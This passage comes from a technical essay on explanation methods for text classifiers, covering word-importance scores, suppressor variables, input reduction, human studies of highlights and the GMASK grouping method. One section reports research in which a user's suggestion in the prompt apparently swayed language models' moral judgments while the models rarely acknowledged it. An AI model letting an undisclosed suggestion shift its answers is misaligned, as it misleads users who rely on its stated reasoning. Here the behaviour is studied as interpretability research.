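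Chen and colleagues argue that the guitar explanation is wrong because it ranks "man" and "a" high, though both words seem irrelevant. This argument is common, but we can't tell by intuition whether the classifier used these words. If it did, the classifier is behaving oddly, and dropping the words from the display would hide that.

People also confuse whether a model uses a word with whether the word is related to the label. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) note in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that most scoring methods are meant to find features that influence a model's decision, while readers often take a high score as evidence that the feature is linked to what the model predicts. For example, if a method highlights a brain region in a model that predicts a disease, researchers will typically discuss the region as a correlate or even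 a cause of the disease.

### Label clues in the inference data

"Man" and "a" could have influenced the guitar prediction because of habits among the people who wrote the data. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues describe these habits in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). For entailed captions, workers often removed information about gender or number. Given a premise about a woman talking to two men on a loading dock, one worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock." For neutral captions, workers often added a purpose, such as selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". For contradictions, they often added a negation.

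These habits explain how a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can reach the 67% accuracy mentioned earlier. They also seem to affect classifiers that see both sentences. A decomposable attention model, the type in the guitar example, was right on 92.4% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, but on only 69.4% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. This gap may be partly because the first group is easier in other ways. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) describes the use of such clues as unintentional and warns that it inflates test results.

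If workers tend to turn "man" into "person" when they write entailments, then "man" in a hypothesis is weak evidence against entailment, and a classifier could learn this. But all three captions the worker wrote for the guitar photo begin with "A man", so neither word helps distinguish the labels there. The match between the two occurrences of "man", discussed earlier, may matter more.

None of this shows that the classifier used either word, and the group method that Chen and colleagues propose put both in its less important groups. To check, someone could rerun the classifier after replacing "man" with "person" in both sentences, then in the hypothesis only, and after replacing "a" with "one". If the output for "contradiction" barely changed, IMASK probably ranked the words too high, though another word might have compensated for the replacement.

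### Suppressor variables

A classifier can also have a good reason to use a word that is equally common under every label. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain it with two inputs:

x₁ = z + noise

x₂ = noise

The label z is either 1 or −1. The second input, x₂, contains only noise, so on its own it carries no information about the label. But the same noise distorts x₁, so subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives exactly z. If the noise is also either 1 or −1, there are four equally likely cases.

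| Label z | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A model that uses only x₁ is always right when x₁ is 2 or −2 but only half the time when x₁ is 0, so its overall accuracy is 75%. A model that uses only x₂ is right 50% of the time, no better than chance, while a model that uses both is always right.

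In the second case, the output is 1. With a baseline of 0 for both inputs, deletion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, even though x₂ has no information about the label. Conditional replacement, which fills in a removed input using the other one, still gives x₂ half the credit.

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a version with normally distributed noise. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values with either kind of replacement all assigned importance to the suppressor. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. The methods that gave the suppressor 0 all use statistics from the training data. One of them measures how each input varies together with the model's output. In the table, this covariance is 1 for x₁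 and 0 for x₂.

A text classifier could use a suppressor in a similar way. Suppose exuberant reviewers write more praise and more exclamation marks, whether or not they like a film. Exclamation marks are then equally common in positive and negative reviews, but a classifier can use them to discount some of the praise. An exclamation mark would get a negative score for the "positive" class, and a reader might wrongly conclude that people use it to complain. The word "a" could also act as a suppressor in a classifier that measures how similar two captions are. Most captions contain "a", so the classifier might need to discount it.

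### Whether crediting a suppressor is an error

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a method that assigns importance to suppressors is unfit for most of its intended purposes. They propose, as a minimum requirement, that a feature should get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the label. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. A good model adjusts for age because normal blood pressure depends on it, but a doctor who sees a high score for age may mistake it for a risk factor. Similarly, a hiring model may use a protected characteristic either to exploit it or to remove its influence from other inputs, and one can't tell which from the score.

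They add that the usual tests won't reveal the problem. Removing the suppressor makes predictions worse, so a test that deletes top-ranked features will count the suppressor's high score as faithful. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) also treats credit for suppressors as a false positive and tries to reduce it.

The argument for crediting suppressors is that models are less accurate without them. Removing x₂ lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, so an explanation that omits x₂ leaves out half of the calculation. Haufe and colleagues concede that most methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they question whether the model really "uses" x₂, because its output doesn't depend on the noise. The output stays the same when the noise changes because x₁ and x₂ change together, but it can change when someone deletes only one word from a text.

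Requiring a word to be associated with the label also excludes some words that matter. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that variables can carry information together that neither carries alone. Suppose a collection of sentence pairs mentions guitars and banjos equally often under every label, and the label depends only on whether both sentences name the same instrument. Neither "guitar" nor "banjo" is associated with the label, so a method that met the requirement couldn't credit either word, although together they determine the answer. Wilming and colleagues exclude interacting features from their analysis.

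Crediting a suppressor is correct if the reader wants to know which words a classifier used, but wrong if the reader wants to know which words indicate the label. A list of scores is a poor guide for both purposes because it doesn't distinguish words that supply evidence from words that correct for something else.

### Deleting the unimportant words

If word scores identify what a prediction depends on, deleting the lowest-ranked words should leave the important ones. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested this with a procedure they call input reduction:

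1. Estimate each word's deletion score from the gradient.
2. Remove the word with the lowest score.
3. Score the remaining words again and repeat, stopping before a removal would change the prediction.

To find the shortest possible texts, they also tried removing any of up to five low-ranked words at each step. They applied this to questions about a passage, questions about an image, and inference pairs, in which they shortened only the hypothesis. They then gave people either the full or the shortened versions of 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly.

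| Task | Average words left | Human accuracy, full text | Human accuracy, shortened text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 2.3 | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| Questions about an image | 2.3 | 76.1% | 40.6% |
| Inference: entailment | 1.5 (all labels) | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| Inference: neutral | 1.5 (all labels) | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| Inference: contradiction | 1.5 (all labels) | 76.2% | 60.6% |

The figures for questions about a passage are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping answers. The models' predictions stayed the same by design, and their confidence fell only slightly on passages and inference pairs and rose on images. In one pair, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model predicted "contradiction" with a probability of 0.977, and still did so with a probability of 0.706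 when "dancing" was the only word left in the hypothesis. In another example, reducing the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did" raised the model's confidence in the correct answer from 0.78 to 0.91.

People may have reached 60.6% accuracy on contradictions just by avoiding "entailment" when the hypothesis was meaningless, which would also explain their very low accuracy on entailed pairs. Their accuracy on contradictions therefore doesn't show that the remaining words contained good evidence. People preferred the shortened texts to texts cut to the same length by random deletion only 42% to 62% of the time, depending on the task and label.

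The network's output for "dancing" alone may not show how it handled the full sentence. The network learned from complete captions, and a one-word hypothesis is unlike almost anything in its training. Feng and colleagues argue that neural networks are overconfident on such inputs because they are not trained to give uncertain outputs. LIME and Shapley values have the same problem, since they also rely on outputs for texts with many words missing.

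The words ranked most important also changed during input reduction. One question asked which company won a free advertisement through a contest. At one step, "advertisement" had the highest deletion score of the remaining words. Removing one low-ranked word then gave it the lowest. The words left after input reduction therefore need not have ranked high in the full text, and even if they look odd, that doesn't prove the original ranking was odd.

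In some cases a low score correctly exposed odd behaviour. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" ranked as the least important word. A person can't answer without it, because the passage discusses two teams. The network still found the right answer without it, and was slightly more confident about where the answer begins. The verb "practiced" appears only in the sentence about the Broncos, so the network may have matched that word and ignored the team. Feng and colleagues consider this a failure of the model, not the explanation.

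To test their account, they trained the networks further to be unsure about shortened texts. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed, but input reduction now stopped earlier. Passage questions kept 5.0 words on average instead of 2.3, and hypotheses kept 2.2 instead of 1.5. For example, a hypothesis previously reduced to "dancing" was now reduced to "two man dancing". People's accuracy on the shortened passage questions rose from 31.7% to 51.6%. Further training with randomly shortened texts didn't have this effect. Because the reduction procedure didn't change, at least some of the nonsense came from the networks.

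Clues to the label in the training data may be another cause. Feng and colleagues used one network to shorten hypotheses, then tested 50 per label on a decomposable attention model, which gave the same answer 81.3% of the time. This suggests that the odd words weren't specific to one network, and such clues would explain the agreement. All of these networks predate BERT, so the word counts may not be typical of current classifiers.

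### Planted evidence

Importance scores are easier to check when researchers control which words a classifier can use. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) did this with 12,000 beer reviews in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They labeled the reviews at random, so the content no longer predicted the label. Then they changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network trained on these reviews reached over 97% accuracy, which was possible only by using the articles.

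A reader who saw "a" at the top of a ranking for this network would probably make the mistake of rejecting the explanation. Attention weights, which many people would read as an explanation, did not make the importance of articles clear. Articles made up 7.9% of the words in the test reviews and received 8.6% of the attention. Their average share of attention over eleven training runs was 10.3%.

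In a harder version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. The articles in the second half were either all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. One network's attention fell almost entirely on the informative articles, but Zhou and colleagues did not get this result consistently when they repeated the training. Across eleven runs, the informative articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

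Rationale models first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. When tested with the simple articles, nearly all of them selected the right words. With the decoys, they still selected almost only articles, but some chose decoys and missed informative articles. This problem was worse in the version trained by reinforcement learning. So even when a classifier receives only the selected words, it may ignore some of them.

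Zhou and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, only on images, to which they added watermarks, blurring and other artefacts. SHAP did best, but when the region that could contain the artefact covered 40% of the image, that region received on average 69% of the total credit instead of nearly all of it. *Feature salience* (2026) examines the related possibility that conspicuous features such as watermarks attract high scores whatever their relation to the label. According to Haufe and colleagues, a controlled study found this bias even for features absent from the training data. Nobody in these studies tested whether conspicuous words also attract high scores in this way.

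Planted evidence shows which words carry information about the label but not how the network combines them. A beer review usually contains several articles, all with the same information, so the network may need only one or two. Deletion might then give each article a score near zero, as it does with synonyms. Zhou and colleagues partly avoid this problem by adding up the credit for all articles. Their results still justify their recommendation to test a method on a classifier that has to use known features before trusting the method on a real one.

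### Missing words and repeated training

Sometimes a word's absence is the evidence for a label, but a display can only colour words that are in the text. Zhou and colleagues allow for this in their image tests by counting the importance assigned to any place where an artefact could have been. They found that the methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence.

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 copies of RoBERTa on ten-word sentences. The copies had the same data and settings but different random seeds, which control things like the order of the examples. In one dataset, every sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the label. The researchers picked 100 models with perfect accuracy and scored the words by relevance propagation. The scores were nearly identical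 across models, and only the name scored high.

They then replaced "James" with a random word, so the only clue to the second label was that "John" was missing. The models still reached perfect accuracy, but for sentences without "John", the correlation between one model's scores and the average of the others fell to about 0.7. The highest average scores tended to go to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and next to the replaced word. No word in these sentences indicated the label, but the words were scored anyway, so a reader would see a ranking topped by arbitrary words even though the models had learned a simple and sensible rule.

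In real texts, the scores were more stable for models that sorted research abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics than for models that sorted French press articles into news and opinion. The researchers suggest that the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, while sorting the articles depends more on relations between words. They acknowledge that differences in length and language could also affect stability.

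Scores that vary between models aren't necessarily wrong, because models with the same accuracy may reach their answers in different ways. Loncour and colleagues leave open how the variation relates to faithfulness. But the guitar ranking comes from one trained classifier, and a copy trained with another seed might also answer "contradiction" but rank a different word in place of "man". An odd word in one ranking is therefore weak evidence about the data or about classifiers of that type.

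### Filler tokens

In language models, high scores often go to tokens with no meaning of their own, such as line breaks and punctuation. In Nguyen's experiments on factual questions, described earlier, formatting tokens also received much of the credit. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* that some of these scores reflect a real effect, even though they look like noise.

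Researchers asked two language models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, whether the author of a personal story was in the wrong. In half the cases, they added to the prompt that the user thought so. This lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and DeepSeek's from 72.3% to 62.5%, but the researchers found explicit acknowledgements of the suggestion in only 4 of 500 responses from Gemma and 113 of 500 from DeepSeek.

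To find where the suggestion had its effect, the researchers kept each response fixed and trained a small module to edit the model's internal state at every token, so that its predictions resembled those it would have made under the other prompt. They then scored each edit with integrated gradients. In Gemma, 29.5% of the four-space indents were among the top 5% of tokens. Line breaks and words from the question, such as "wrong" and "author", also scored high.

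The researchers then checked these scores on the original models. They took the internal states at the filler tokens from a run with one prompt and put them into a run with the other. For Gemma, this removed 11.4% of the difference between the two sets of predictions. Replacing the states at the question's words as well raised the figure to 16.2%. For DeepSeek, replacing both sets of states removed 19.3%. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen states had a much smaller effect. The filler tokens therefore carried part of the suggestion's influence, though more than 80% of the difference remained.

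An indent can matter because a transformer mixes information from earlier tokens into its internal state at each position. By the middle of the network, the state at an indent may contain information about the user's suggestion. The high score belongs to that state, and someone who saw a highlighted blank space couldn't tell what the state contained. A classifier could store information at "a" in the same way. Im and colleagues studied only one kind of prompt and scored internal edits instead of input words, so their results don't show that this happened in the guitar pair.

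## What people conclude from highlighted words

A highlight can mislead because its score is wrong or because the reader draws the wrong conclusion from a correct score. Input marginalisation gave "hot", "air" and "balloons" scores near zero because BERT could predict those words, and careful reading could not have corrected that error. The deletion score of 3 for "bad" in "not bad" is correct, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that the classifier treats "bad" as praise.

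Better scores would not fix that second mistake. Researchers have studied how people read highlights by asking them how important a coloured word looks or what they predict the classifier will do.

### How important a coloured word looks

The first study in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) used no classifier, so wrong importance scores could not explain its results. Fifty crowdworkers saw 150 short sentences from online reviews, with each word in a random shade of red that supposedly showed its importance to a sentiment classifier. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. If two words with the same shade got different ratings, the difference came from the reader, the text or the display.

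The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should, but ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The researchers suggest they rose because a longer word gets a larger patch of colour. If so, "electric" in the guitar pair might look more important than "a" even if both had the same score.

People's own opinions also affected their ratings. They rated words with a strongly positive or negative meaning higher than other words highlighted in the same shade, apparently because they were partly judging how much the word would matter to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, unsure why a full stop would be important.

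Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking system, and then with 60 new English-speaking participants and integrated gradients from a real sentiment classifier. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, but strong sentiment affected them only in the first.

The third study also showed the scores as bars instead of coloured backgrounds, and the effect of word length disappeared. This supports the idea that the area of colour causes the effect. But even with bars, people still judged a word relative to the others in its sentence. The researchers also adjusted the colours to cancel the expected errors. This removed a drift in the ratings over the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

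Jacovi and colleagues used the same rating task to test whether one word's shade changes how people read the word next to it. In "headquartered in New York since", for example, the rating of "York" might depend on the shade of "New", which belongs to the same phrase, or on the shade of "since", which doesn't. Participants saw 150 Wikipedia sentences, supposedly from a system that separates facts from non-facts. In one experiment, 64 crowdworkers saw random shades, and in the other, 36 saw shades based on Shapley values estimated for a real language model.

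When words were shaded at random, a left-hand neighbour in the same phrase pulled a word's rating towards its own shade, so a dark "New" made a moderately shaded "York" seem more important. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a dark one made the word seem less important. When the shades showed Shapley values, only a right-hand neighbour in the same phrase had a clear effect, and its direction depended on how dark the rated word was. The researchers suspect the results differ because the Shapley values of neighbouring words depend on each other, while random shades don't. The second experiment was also smaller. The experiments are good evidence that neighbours affect ratings, but they don't establish a simple rule for how.

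The neighbour's effect is small compared with the effect of the word's own shade. The F statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from the noise, was 581 for the word's own shade, 16 for its length and at most 1.5 for a neighbour. In the experiment with Shapley values, the figures were 19, 4 and 1.1. These statistics give only a rough idea of relative size, because they aren't differences in rating points. Jacovi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect exists in one plausible setting.

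It is also unclear whether the shift within a phrase is a mistake. Someone who sees a dark "New" and a pale "York" may reasonably suspect that the model used "New York" as a unit, and that the separate scores don't show this. One of Schuff and colleagues' participants, shown a red "it" in a sentence ending "took care of it", commented that "it" means nothing outside the phrase. But they concluded that the system must be judging the word by itself, because the spaces between the words had no colour. The effect of word length is more clearly a mistake, because there is no good reason to think that a larger patch of colour means a more important word.

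### Predicting what the classifier will do

Ratings show how people read the colours, but not whether they understand the classifier. Hase and Bansal's simulation tests, described earlier, are more informative about that. In those tests, 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions in all. Half of the classifier's outputs in the forward test were wrong, so people couldn't do well just by working out the correct label.

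On excerpts from film reviews, people predicted the classifier's output correctly 62.7% of the time without explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point (95% confidence interval about −8.6 to 10.6). On census records, where the classifier predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, LIME raised people's accuracy from 70.7% by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval about 2.4 to 20.1). LIME's scores therefore helped people understand the census classifier. The study found no clear benefit for text, but it was too small to rule out a useful one.

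Hase and Bansal don't give a definite reason for the difference. One possible reason is that every census record has the same few features, such as age and education, so what people learn about a feature from one record applies to the next. But a word highlighted in one review may not occur in the next.

One of their failures looks at first like a case of words acting together. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The label became negative when "teary" replaced "bittersweet", "vibrant" replaced "rich" and "devoid" replaced "human". LIME had highlighted all three original words but gave each a weight below 0.04, compared with a constant of 0.91. Taken at face value, these weights imply that removing all three words would change the predicted probability by less than 0.12. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after people saw explanations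 from the various methods.

LIME's weights describe the effect of removing words, not replacing them. "Devoid" might have changed the label on its own. The explanation didn't help predict the new sentence's label, but the example doesn't show that an interaction between words was the reason.

Rules may help people see when an explanation doesn't apply. In the user study for *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people with rules predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort than people with linear explanations, the kind LIME produces, or with none. In their version of the test, Hase and Bansal balanced the cases by whether the model was right and required people to predict every case, so that rules covering only a few cases would have no advantage. Anchors then improved predictions on text by only 1.7 points, with an interval from about −7.7 to 11.1.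 Part of the benefit in the original study may therefore have come from knowing when not to make a prediction. That knowledge is useful, but it doesn't help people predict the cases the rule leaves out.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let 173 crowdworkers experiment with classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, so they have few firm ideas about which words should matter. For each review, participants first guessed the classifier's label. They then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the experience the review described. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We". The classifier's confidence updated as they typed.

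Each person practised on 20 reviews and took a test on 10 others. Highlights appeared only during practice, after the person had guessed. The table gives the results for a BERT classifier.

| Shown during practice | Labels guessed correctly | Fall in confidence during test (points) | Labels changed during test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
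| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Coefficients of a linear imitator | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| The same coefficients and lists of top words | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

None of the explanations clearly helped people guess the label. For editing, only the explanation in the last row was clearly better than no explanation. Arora and colleagues estimate its advantage at 14.3 points of confidence, with an interval from 8.7 to 19.9, after adjusting for the different test reviews.

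The researchers trained the linear imitator, an additive model, to copy BERT's labels. It agreed with BERT on 88.2% of a large set of other hotel reviews. The researchers highlighted words by their coefficients in the imitator and also showed people the 20 words it associated most strongly with each label. These lists apply to every review, while LIME and integrated gradients describe one review at a time. People seem to have used the lists, since about one edit in five involved a listed word.

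During practice, people who saw integrated gradients highlights lowered BERT's confidence by 6.7 points more than people without explanations, but this advantage disappeared in the test, when the highlights were gone. People edited highlighted words far more often than chance would predict, so inattention doesn't explain the poor results. With LIME, 49% of substitutions were on the 20% of words with the strongest highlights. People can therefore use highlights to decide where to edit one review without learning much that helps them with the next.

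The study also included a logistic regression classifier, which adds up a fixed contribution from each word. The highlights showed its actual coefficients, so the scores could not be wrong. People correctly guessed its label 54.5% of the time with highlights and 53.1% without them, which was not a statistically significant difference. During practice, the highlights helped people lower the classifier's confidence by an extra 13.8 points, but in the test the gain was only about 3 points. The paper's text describes this gain as significant, but its table gives an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

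Even exact scores for an additive classifier didn't noticeably improve people's guesses, which makes it harder to blame interactions between words for the similar result with BERT. People may struggle to remember many weights and add them up. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people could predict the output of a linear model of property prices when it had two features, but not when it had eight.

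### Words that seem to point the wrong way

A correct score can also look like an error. In reviews of car products, "fit" predicts a negative review and "problems" a positive one. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, explain that people mention fit mostly when a product doesn't fit, because they take a good fit for granted. "Problems" often appears in phrases such as "without any problems".

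Qu and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers on Amazon reviews in five product categories and picked out words that strongly predicted whether a review was positive or negative, but in the direction most people would not expect. They showed each of 300 crowdworkers four of these words. Participants judged whether each word indicated a positive or negative review, listed situations in which it would do so, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The correct answer to this last question was always yes, because leaving the word out made the classifier significantly less accurate.

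Without help, people got the direction right 50% of the time, and 25% of their answers both got the direction right and accepted the word as strong evidence. Random guessing would produce the same figures. This group saw only the word, without a score or a colour, so the result measures what people expect of such words, not how they misread a highlight. Still, it suggests that many people would find a correct highlight on "fit" baffling.

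Five other groups of 50 each got a different kind of help. One saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word. Another saw 25 positive and 25 negative reviews, and a third saw short phrases from both kinds of review, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for the word "minutes". Of the last two groups, one saw the pie chart with the reviews and the other saw it with the phrases.

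People who saw the phrases for context judged the direction more accurately and more often gave a valid reason. They were also more likely to accept the word as strong evidence, but this increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). Full reviews helped people give reasons but didn't clearly improve their judgement of direction. With the pie chart alone, people gave more correct answers but were no better at explaining them, and they found the tool no more helpful or trustworthy than having no tool. Qu and colleagues warn that such a chart can persuade people to accept a word as evidence without understanding why it is. Showing the phrases and the chart together improved both answers and reasons but didn't make people more confident.

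These phrases explain why "problems" is useful in the training data, but not how the classifier scores a review. It scores every word separately, so "problems" has the same coefficient after "without any" as after "nothing but". The researchers also removed very common words before training, and the usual lists of such words include "no", so "no problems" was probably reduced to "problems". It would therefore also be a mistake to conclude from the phrases that the classifier understands negation. To predict its output, a reader needs to know that "problems" raises the score for "positive" even when a customer is complaining.

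Qu and colleagues also tested whether a language model could identify such words in advance. They asked one to judge the sentiment of 600 words, and its answers had a correlation of 0.91 with people's first impressions. Software could therefore plausibly detect which highlighted words need their own explanation.

### Language models as readers

Other researchers ask a language model, instead of a person, to make the predictions. Hong and Roth (*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, 2026) used this approach to compare important words with important sentences. They took 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. One of three language models answered the first question, and an explanation method identified the parts of the passage that had most influenced the answer. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted how the first model would answer the other question, once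 without the explanation and once with it.

The table shows how much each explanation changed the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's real answer, in percentage points.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and its top token | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
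| The model's own step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Naming the top token barely helped the judge, and naming two or three changed little. Hong and Roth argue that isolated words lack the context a predictor needs. But adding the top token to the sentence reduced the benefit, even though it gave the judge more information. This suggests that showing single words can distract as well as omit context, at least for this judge. When a language model rewrote the evidence as a fluent sentence, the gain was only 1.7 to 2.4 points.

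The large gains are hard to interpret. The judge had the whole passage in every condition, so the sentence only showed it where to look. That sentence concerned the first question, so it isn't obvious why it would help so much with a different one. The explanation may have helped the judge understand the passage or the task rather than the particular model whose answers it was predicting. Hong and Roth found evidence of this for step-by-step reasoning. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's answers, but also by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers.

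*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can succeed without using the explanation. The judges were language models that had to predict the output of text classifiers, and the texts were balanced so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A judge that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, judges scored above 70% with only a description of the task and the names of the labels. To reach 70%, a judge that predicts every correct output must also match 40% of the classifier's errors. Judges can presumably do this because some texts mislead both models in the same way.

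Explanations added little to the judges' predictions. LIME's word scores improved the predictions of one judge, Qwen-3.5-9B, by a small but statistically significant amount. On film reviews, the judges' predictions matched the true label almost every time, whatever explanation they received. Explanations helped most on a difficult task with easily confused labels, such as "anger" and "annoyance". Telling the judge to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

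Hiding the label names didn't solve the problem. When the judge saw only names like "Class_0", the best concept-based explanation was one that revealed what each class stood for but gave no information about how the classifier worked.

The results for tokens and sentences are still useful, but they show less if the model judge ignored some explanations. Hong and Roth measured the change from a test without explanations, so a judge that ignored all of them would show no gain. Their judge clearly responded to sentences, but the result for tokens is less certain because the judge may have ignored a word on its own that a person would have found useful. Poché and colleagues say their findings don't establish that judges leave explanations unused. However, they studied classifiers and Hong and Roth studied question answering, and neither set of results with model judges shows how people would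 read the same highlights.

### Whether related words cause the misreading

Most of these studies show at best that highlighting single words helps little. They don't show that the highlights fail because words are related. Hase and Bansal didn't separate texts in which the classifier combined words from texts in which it didn't. Arora and colleagues found that highlights also failed to improve people's guesses about a logistic regression model, in which no words interacted. Sentences did better than tokens when a model was the judge, but sentences also differ from tokens in length and fluency, so the number of related words they contain may not explain the result.

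Jacovi and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the relation between words. The shades were random, so neither the classifier nor the scoring method could have caused the effect, and the comparison of words inside and outside phrases shows that the link between two words changes how people read their colours. But participants rated importance and didn't predict any output, so the study doesn't show that related words give people a wrong picture of a classifier.

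A more direct test could use the three two-word models from earlier, which have the same Shapley values but different outputs once a word is removed. People would see the values and predict each model's output after the removal. Someone who relied on the values alone would have to give the same answer for all three models and could be right about only one.

Readers also know what the words mean, so they might guess that "awful" can stand in for "terrible", or that "not" needs "bad". These guesses would sometimes be right, but the classifier might not treat the words as a person would. An experiment could choose pairs of words with known interactions, match them with pairs that have the same scores but whose effects simply add, and ask people what happens to the classifier's output when one word is removed. If people made more mistakes on the interacting pairs, the interaction would be the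 likely cause. Showing half of the participants the size of the interaction as well would test whether they made those mistakes because they lacked that information.

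## Scoring groups of words and their interactions

An explanation must score units larger than a single word to show how words act together. For sentence pairs like the guitar example, Chen and colleagues propose GMASK (short for "group mask"), which sorts the words into groups and learns which groups the classifier needs to reach its answer.

### How GMASK works

To save time, GMASK starts from the ten words that the single-word method IMASK ranks highest. It counts how many of them come from each sentence and uses the smaller count as the number of groups, which was four for the guitar pair.

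GMASK then learns two kinds of probability. The membership probability φᵢ(g) is the chance that word i belongs to group g. The importance ψ(g) is the chance that g is the one group to keep. Each word's membership probabilities add up to 1, and so do the importances of the groups. All groups start out equally likely, and training repeats these steps:

1. Assign each word to a group at random, using its membership probabilities.
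2. Pick one group at random, using the importances.
3. Keep the embeddings of the words in that group and set the others to zero.
4. Run the classifier and record the probability it still gives to its original label.
5. Adjust φ and ψ to lower this loss:

loss = −ln(probability of the original label) − γ₁ × [H(first sentence) + H(second sentence)] + γ₂ × H(importances)

H is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when one group has all the probability and highest when all groups have equal shares. For each sentence, GMASK averages the membership probabilities of its words and takes the entropy of that average. The minus sign in front rewards an even spread, so that every group receives words from both sentences. The last term instead concentrates most of the importance on one or a few groups. Chen and colleagues set γ₁ to 10 and γ₂ to 1 because these values worked well in their experiments.

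After training, each word gets a weighted sum as its score:

score of word i = sum over groups g of φᵢ(g) × ψ(g)

Suppose two groups have importances of 0.8 and 0.2. If "guitar" belongs to the first with probability 0.9, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If "man" belongs to the first with probability 0.1, its score is 0.26.

This last step turns the groups back into one score per word. If two groups each have an importance of 0.45, "guitar" and "banjo" both score 0.45 whether they share a group or belong to different ones. The membership probabilities would show the difference, and Chen and colleagues draw them in their illustration of the guitar pair. But all their tests, and the highlights they compare with other methods, use only the final scores.

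The reward for even spreading causes a second problem. With two groups, splitting one sentence's words 90/10 instead of evenly raises the loss by about 3.7, the same increase as when the probability of the original label falls from 1 to 0.025. The loss can therefore strongly favor an even split even when another grouping would preserve the prediction better. For example, the reward tends to separate "electric" and "guitar", although they form a phrase, because they come from the same sentence.

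Spreading words evenly also determines how much credit each sentence receives. If a sentence's words are spread equally over t groups, their average score is 1/t, because the importances add up to 1. Both sentences then have the same average among the ten preselected words. If a classifier judged only the hypothesis, the explanation would still credit the premise equally, hiding a shortcut that a user might want to find.

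### Testing a ranking by deletion

Chen and colleagues test their rankings mainly with a deletion metric, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It deletes the top-ranked word, then the top two, and so on up to U words, and records each time how far the probability of the predicted label has fallen:

AOPC = 1/(U + 1) × sum for u = 1 to U of [p(full text) − p(text without the top u words)]

The result is averaged over all test examples. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 as three words are removed in turn, the drops from 0.9 are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and the AOPC for that example is 1.4/4 = 0.35. A higher score means the ranking puts influential words earlier. The table gives the scores for U = 10 on the inference data and three collections of possible paraphrases.

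| Classifier | Data | GMASK | IMASK | IBA | L2X | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | Inference | **0.361** | 0.324 | 0.354 | 0.299 | 0.286 |
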